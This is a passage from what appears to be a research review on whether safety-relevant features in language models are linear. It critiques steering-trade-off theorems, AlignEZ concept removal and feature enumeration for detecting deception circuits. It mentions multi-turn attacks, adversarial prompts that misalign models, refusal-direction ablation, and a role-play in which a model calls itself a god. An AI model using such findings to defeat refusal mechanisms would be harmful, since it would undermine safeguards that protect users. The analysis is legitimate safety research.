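In one script, the assistant made increasingly strange claims about chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The margin became negative for questions about that subject but stayed positive for general science questions, so the same probe failed on one set and worked on the other at the same point in the conversation. This is hard to explain as a shift of the whole factuality direction, which should have affected both sets.

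The direction may instead track which answer fits the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written on request caused much smaller shifts. The accuracy of the model's own answers also fell, from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

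On this reading, the direction is linear and fairly stable, but calling it "factual" is a mistake. Lampinen and colleagues tried to prevent this mistake by including opposite-day examples when they fitted the probe. Those examples rule out a direction that simply tracks an instruction to invert every answer, but not one that tracks a role.

The readings shifted in much the same way when Gemma generated its own side of a similar conversation instead of being given a script. Model size mattered more. The shifts were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and there was little change in the 4-billion-parameter one. On Qwen3 14B, the researchers could reproduce only the opposite-day result, because the model was unreliable on the subtler questions even without a conversation.

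Lampinen and colleagues also found that, in some conversations, steering had opposite effects at different points. They had fitted their probes to activations at the answer but steered before the model answered, so the steering experiment doesn't test whether the representations they probed cause behaviour. They tested only a few conversations.

The evidence on harm and refusal is thinner. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, report that harmfulness directions shift over a conversation and differ from those found with single prompts, although their analysis is correlational. *ALTSTEER* (2026) found more stability, but with a much milder test than a long role-play. When one harmless question and reply came before each harmful request, the share of requests that activated its refusal detector fell only from 93.0% to 89.5%.

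### Linear features with more than one dimension

Language models contain curved arrangements, such as the circles that Engels and colleagues found for the days of the week and the months. But Yao and colleagues argue that these are compatible with linearity, because a linear feature can occupy a plane or a larger flat subspace instead of a line. Moving one day ahead means rotating the circle by about 51 degrees, which is a linear map of that plane. Adding a fixed vector can't do this, because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday.

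The four exclusive-or points also lie in a plane. If the first coordinate records whether a request is harmful and the second whether some condition holds, a linear probe can read either coordinate perfectly. Later layers then compute refusal from these two linear features. This is compatible with the linear representation hypothesis, but only if refusal itself is not claimed to be a direction at that layer.

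This reply can't be tested if its defenders can make the subspace as large as they like. Any 100 activations lie in a flat space of at most 99 dimensions, so some flat space will always contain the points that researchers sample from a curve. The claim becomes testable if its defenders fix the subspace in advance. Researchers could then ablate that subspace and train a flexible probe on what is left. If the probe could still predict refusal on new requests, the subspace did not contain all the information about refusal.

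## Mathematical arguments about alignment that assume linearity

Some researchers derive conclusions about alignment from the assumption of linearity. Lee and colleagues warn that such a theorem does not apply to any model, layer or dataset where its linear assumption is false. An experimental result remains valid even then, because it is only a record of what happened. The arguments below differ a lot in how much linearity they need, and some of their assumptions are much easier to defend than others.

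### Linear gains and quadratic costs

In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) derive a favourable trade-off for weak steering. They argue that alignment improves in proportion to the steering strength, while helpfulness falls only with its square. Doubling a small steering strength would then double the gain in alignment and quadruple an initially tiny loss of helpfulness.

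They define alignment as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it runs from −1 to 1. Helpfulness is the probability of answering a question correctly. Both depend on the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, and the last step of the model computes those scores as weighted sums of the final activation. The argument therefore doesn't require the model to store harmfulness along a line in its middle layers. It does make three assumptions about how steering the earlier layers changes the final activation:

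- The size of the change is proportional to the steering strength.
- The change favours every aligned answer over every misaligned one by at least a fixed margin.
- On questions unrelated to the steered behaviour, the change raises or lowers the scores of the likeliest answers at random.

The first two assumptions give a lower limit on alignment:

alignment ≥ tanh(Δλα + arctanh B₀)

Here α is the steering strength, B₀ is the alignment without steering, λ converts the strength into the size of the final change, and Δ is the margin. The function tanh is S-shaped, nearly straight in the middle and level as it approaches 1. The first and third assumptions give an upper limit on helpfulness:

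helpfulness ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · c · (1 + k²α²/2))

P₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering, k measures how strongly steering disturbs the scores, and c, a number between 0 and 1, measures how tight the limit is. The limit doesn't cover questions on which steering happens to favour the correct answer over all the others, or all the others over it. With four possible answers, these are half of the cases, and Wolf and colleagues treat them separately. As the steering strength grows, accuracy approaches 0 on the questions the limit covers. On the others, it approaches either 0 or 1, equally often, so the average over all questions approaches 25%, the same as guessing.

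A simpler calculation shows where the square comes from. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a score into a probability. Suppose an aligned and a misaligned answer start out equally likely, and steering at strength α raises the aligned answer's score to α above the other's. Suppose also that the correct answer to an unrelated question scores 2 higher than the incorrect one, so the model gives it with probability σ(2) = 0.881.

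| Steering strength | Probability of the aligned answer | Mean accuracy if steering shifts the lead up or down by α equally often | Mean accuracy if it always shifts the lead down by α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.871 | 0.818 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.842 | 0.731 |

With balanced shifts, the loss is 0.010 at strength 0.5 and 0.039 at strength 1, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples it. The effects of upward and downward shifts nearly cancel, leaving a small loss because the logistic curve is flatter above 2 than below it. When every shift is downward, nothing cancels, and the losses at the same strengths are 0.063 and 0.150. For weak steering, this loss grows in proportion to the strength, as the benefit does. The favourable trade-off therefore depends on side effects averaging out.

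Balanced shifts can also raise mean accuracy. If the correct answer trails by 2, shifts of 1 in either direction raise the mean from 0.119 to 0.158. Even when the shifts cancel on average, individual questions change. In the table, a mean of 0.842 combines questions at 0.953 with questions at 0.731. A better answer to one question doesn't compensate for a dangerous answer to another, so for safety the average may be the wrong quantity to preserve.

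The alignment column matches the proof by Wolf and colleagues when Δλ = 1, since 2σ(α) − 1 = tanh(α/2). Their theorem omits the factor of ½ that appears at the end of the proof, so it gives a rise twice as fast as the one they proved, though the curve has the same shape.

### Comparing the theorem with its experiments

The formula for helpfulness gives only an upper limit on accuracy, and actual accuracy could be far below it. The formula implies that strong steering must eventually do damage, but not that weak steering does little. For weak steering it may not imply any loss, because the limit starts above the unsteered accuracy. With c = 0.25, an illustrative value from Wolf and colleagues, a model that is right 80% of the time has a limit of 94% before any steering. The limit drops below 80% only when kα reaches about 2.45. Their fitted values of k are between 0.33 and 0.66, so this happens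 at steering strengths of roughly 3.7 to 7.4.

The claim that steering causes only a small, quadratic loss in performance therefore rests on their experiments. They steered the pretrained version of Llama 2 13B towards harmlessness and away from racism, and the chat version in the opposite directions, then repeated the tests on Llama 3.1 8B. On the Llama 2 models, a strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse their usual behaviour, while accuracy on exam questions about law, genetics and computer science fell only moderately. On a coding test, performance peaked near zero and fell whether they added the vector or subtracted it. This supports the idea that side effects cancel, because if the vector had mainly lowered the scores of correct answers, subtracting it should have improved performance.

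The straight rise in alignment is weaker evidence for the theorem than it looks. In the tests with harmful instructions, the model always chose its most probable next token, so its response to each instruction switched abruptly from one behaviour to the other at some strength. Wolf and colleagues explain that the average over 100 instructions rises steadily because the switches occur at different strengths. Ten abrupt switches at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and so on up to 2.5 would average out to a nearly straight line.

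They also checked the three assumptions on the Llama 2 models. When the strength was small, the size of the final change grew in proportion to it. On exam questions, the changes in the scores of the ten most likely tokens were approximately normally distributed, and the correct answer's score sometimes rose relative to the others and sometimes fell. This tests the third assumption fairly directly, at least for questions unrelated to harm or racism.

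The evidence for the margin is much weaker. The assumption requires every aligned answer to gain relative to every misaligned one, but the test measured the distance between the averages of the two groups. If three pairs of answers have gaps of 3, 3 and −1, the average gap is positive but the assumption is false. The test covered only three harmful instructions per model. Its two groups were the tokens the model preferred with steering and those it preferred without, so steering was almost certain to separate them.

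This matters most for a corollary that Wolf and colleagues present as a guarantee. Their earlier work had shown that a sufficiently long prompt can misalign an unsteered model. They argue that steering with enough strength produces an aligned answer to any adversarial prompt if the margin holds. By their formula, raising the probability of an aligned answer from 25% to 99% requires Δλα = 2.85. They measured Δλ at 0.1 to 0.4, which would require a strength between about 7 and 28, or twice that with the factor of ½ restored. They expect helpfulness to decay strongly at strengths between 1 and 10. Fitting the formula to the observed behaviour gave larger values of Δλ, 0.5 to 3, which would lower the required strength to about 1 to 6. But those values describe average behaviour on the tested prompts and don't establish a margin for each prompt.

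No single steering strength works against every attack. If an adversarial prompt reduces the aligned answer's probability to 1 in 10,000, raising it to 99% takes 2.4 times the strength needed when it starts at 25%. Wolf and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem that allows a few misranked answers, but it holds only below a maximum strength, so a developer who relies on it can't keep increasing the strength until the answer is safe.

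### Removing one harmful concept at a time

*Alignment, Simplified* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2024), originally called *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?*, makes a stronger assumption about how models arrange concepts. Its method, AlignEZ, prompts a pretrained model to write replies as a helpful agent and as a harmful one. It finds directions that separate the two sets of activations, then uses them to edit the model's activations on new requests.

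Their theory writes the final activation as

h = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + a_k z_k

where each z stands for a harmful, helpful or benign concept and each a is the strength of that concept. The z's are orthonormal, meaning that they all have length one and are perpendicular to one another. Under this assumption, someone who knows a harmful concept's direction can remove it exactly and leave the rest alone. If the harmful concept is (1, 0), a benign one is (0, 1) and the activation is (3, 2), ablation leaves (0, 2).

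In practice one has to estimate the directions, and the theory treats errors in the estimate as random noise. In the case of a single harmful concept, their first theorem simplifies to

share of the harmful concept left on average ≤ N / (γ² + N)

where γ is how much of the true concept the estimate contains and N is the total variance of the errors. Small errors can add up. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, an estimate with γ = 1 and a typical error of only 0.01 along each of the other 4,095 concepts gives N = 0.41, so the edit could leave 29% of the harmful concept. The second theorem shows that the opposite edit strengthens helpful concepts on average. Neither theorem limits how much benign concepts change.

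Superposition conflicts with the orthonormal assumption. In the small network that *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyses, the represented features can all be perpendicular unless they outnumber the dimensions, in which case some must overlap.

If the harmful and benign directions overlap, ablating the harmful one can weaken the benign concept even when the activation contains nothing harmful. Suppose the benign direction is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), and an activation contains only the benign concept at strength 2, which makes it (1.2, 1.6). Ablating the harmful direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 1.6). The benign concept's score, which is the activation's component along (0.6, 0.8), falls from 2 to 1.28.

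The experiments with AlignEZ don't test the orthonormal assumption. Across four tasks and four models, GPT-4 judged AlignEZ's replies better than the original model's more often than it judged them worse, by an average of 7.2 percentage points, and the difference was positive in 87.5% of cases. This is encouraging, especially as the method needed no human preference data. But the version that Adila and colleagues tested edits five layers, chooses directions separately for each request and applies a non-linear function, whereas the theory covers only the last layer and omits the non-linear function. AlignEZ finds its directions by singular value decomposition, which always returns perpendicular directions, even if the model's concepts overlap heavily.

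### Listing every feature

Elhage and colleagues connected linear features to safety through a research goal rather than a theorem. They wanted a way to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. They wrote that being able to list all of a model's features would be "a significant step towards saying that certain types of circuits don't exist". A circuit is a group of connected features that carries out some computation. A complete list might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

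In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues say they expect the list to include deception features, because a model that understands the world has to represent deception, if only to follow a story about a liar. They therefore don't propose searching the list for a deception feature and declaring the model safe if there isn't one. They suggest more limited claims, such as that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. To establish even that, researchers would need to know how features interact as well as which directions represent them.

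Linearity helps make a list possible. If each feature has a direction and only a few features are active at once, compressed sensing techniques can usually recover their strengths from the activation, even when there are more features than dimensions. But researchers need to know all the directions first. Without superposition, they could find one interpretable direction, remove it and continue with what remained. Elhage and colleagues warn that superposition makes features overlap, so researchers can't simply remove a direction even after establishing that it represents a feature. Directional ablation removes a direction in this way, and the example with the benign concept shows what can go wrong.

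A partial list of a model's features can help researchers find problems but cannot prove that there are none. If a model has a million features and researchers have found 99.9% of them, a thousand are missing, and any of these could belong to the circuit that they want to rule out. Nobody can currently measure what share is missing, because there is no definitive list to compare with.

### Comparing the premises with the evidence

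The table shows which premises each argument needs.

| Premise | Quadratic-cost argument (Wolf and colleagues) | Separate removal (Adila and colleagues) | Feature listing (Elhage and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working direction exists | Needed for every prompt that the result covers | Needed for every harmful concept | Needed for every feature, though it may occupy several dimensions |
| The direction is unique | Not needed | Needed, because each concept has one fixed place | Not needed, but the list must be complete |
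| It is stable across contexts | The margin must hold in every context | Needed | Needed, including for unusual inputs |
| Perpendicular concepts are independent | Not needed | Needed | Not needed, because features may overlap |
| Detection implies control | Used to justify the margin | Needed, because one vector both reads and removes | Not needed, but circuits must be understood |
| Side effects average out | Needed for the quadratic rate | Needed for errors in the estimated directions | Not needed |

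There is good evidence that a working direction exists for refusals of harmful requests, since a well-chosen direction controls most of them in many chat models. There is much less evidence that this holds for behaviours in general. Tan and colleagues found some behaviours that barely responded to steering, and others for which steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. In work cited by Lee and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues found that two language models linearly represented relations whose members often appear together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, but not rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives. If that pattern extends to safety, a direction would be hardest to find for the least familiar requests. This is speculative, as the study was not about harmful requests.

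Researchers have found more than one direction for the same behaviour in most of the models they have searched for further directions. This has little effect on the quadratic-cost argument, which needs only one vector that works. It is a bigger problem for removing concepts separately, because a second direction could still produce the behaviour after the first is removed.

The margin that Wolf and colleagues define may also change during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found that a factuality direction could reverse during a conversation for some questions and keep working for others. If the effect of steering on aligned answers also reversed for some questions, the margin would become negative for those questions, and stronger steering would make aligned answers less likely. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

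Perpendicular directions can still interact. Wollschläger and colleagues needed a separate condition, representational independence, because ablating one of two perpendicular directions changed the activation along the other in later layers. Ong and colleagues cite a study of personality traits by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, in which making the steering vectors perpendicular didn't stop the traits from interfering with each other. The theory behind AlignEZ avoids interactions between layers by editing only the last one, but the practical method doesn't.

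Wolf and colleagues partly infer their margin from how well steering vectors classify activations in earlier layers. This inference can fail, because the inverted vectors in attention heads classified a concept accurately but steered against it. The objection is moderate, since inversion was rare and much weaker in the outputs of whole layers, which are closer to where Wolf and colleagues add their vectors. They also measured the effect on the final scores, which is safer than inferring it from classification.

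The premise that side effects average out has the most direct evidence against it. Each entry in the cross-effect matrix of Ong and colleagues is an average over many prompts, so side effects that were positive as often as negative would have averaged close to zero. But a third to a half of the entries differed significantly from zero, while random directions barely changed the scores. The random noise in the theory therefore seems to describe random vectors better than the vectors people use.

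These results needn't contradict the exam results, because working habits and factual knowledge may respond differently. Arditi and colleagues also found little change on most general benchmarks after ablating the refusal direction, but lower TruthfulQA scores in all 13 models. Steering may have roughly random effects on facts unrelated to its target but systematic effects on related behaviours. Safety behaviours tend to be related to one another, so a developer shouldn't assume that the damage to them is quadratic. Some effects on safety may still be quadratic. In one test by Li and Kasneci, a steering vector increased harmful compliance by similar amounts whether they added or subtracted it, as a second-order effect would.

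The audit better supports linear theory as a local approximation. Ong and colleagues tested whether a straight line adequately described how each significant side effect grew with steering strength. They rejected the straight line for 12% to 23% of the prompt-level results, depending on the model, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Adding a curved term raised the share of variance explained, but the median increase was only 0.06 to 0.075. They conclude that the curvature is real but small.

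That conclusion applies within their calibrated steering strengths, which they chose to keep the text coherent. They also ran the test only on side effects with a significant slope, so it could have missed effects that grow purely with the square of the strength. Within those limits, the result supports treating steering as locally linear, but it weakens the case that steering can produce the wanted behavior with little harm. If an unwanted side effect is linear and doesn't cancel across prompts, the harm grows in proportion to the strength, as in the last column of the logistic example.

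Other studies support part of the trade-off. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites experiments by Soo and colleagues in which weak steering changed behaviour while preserving capabilities, and stronger steering increasingly damaged them. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) looked for the largest change in behaviour that didn't cause too much loss on a protected set of benchmarks, then fixed the settings before further tests. The chosen vectors worked much better than the controls, but some still damaged capabilities outside the protected set, and their effects didn't always carry over cleanly to open-ended writing. Weak steering can therefore change behaviour with little loss of capability, but the measured loss depends on which capabilities are tested.

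### What an idealised model can justify

A defender of these arguments can reply that idealised models are supposed to leave things out. Elhage and colleagues study small artificial networks because they know exactly which features those networks contain, whereas nobody knows this for a real language model. They treat the networks as proxies and judge them by whether their predictions fit observations of real models. They expect some findings, such as superposition itself, to carry over, but are much less certain about the detailed geometry.

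The same defence works for the argument that performance loss is quadratic in steering strength, if it is read as claiming only that random side effects reduce performance little when steering is weak. Read this way, the argument identifies a mechanism and suggests that it is useful to measure whether performance has a slope or a peak at zero strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) uses theory in a similarly limited way. It analyses difference-in-means steering in a simplified model of next-token prediction to narrow the range of strengths a developer needs to test. The upper end of the range is the point at which the output clearly degenerates, for example by no longer depending on the prompt. The paper also checks its predictions on real models, and lists contexts that mix several concepts as one of the gaps between theory and practice.

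The premises of a safety guarantee have to hold in cases that nobody has tested. Even if a premise held on all of 100 randomly chosen prompts, it could still fail on up to about 3% of similar prompts, at the 95% confidence level. An attacker will search for the prompts on which it fails instead of choosing at random. In the toy models that Elhage and colleagues studied, features that often occur together tend to form perpendicular sets. One could use such a set to understand a model on a narrow range of inputs, but they argue that useful statements about safety need accounts that hold for "the full distribution (and off distribution)".

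A developer could check some premises while the model runs instead of assuming them. For a new prompt, they could compare the next-token scores with and without steering to see which tokens gained. To compute the margin, though, they would also have to label the possible tokens as aligned or misaligned at every step of the reply. A single token is often too little to base that label on, since a reply that begins with "Sure" may go on to give harmless advice.
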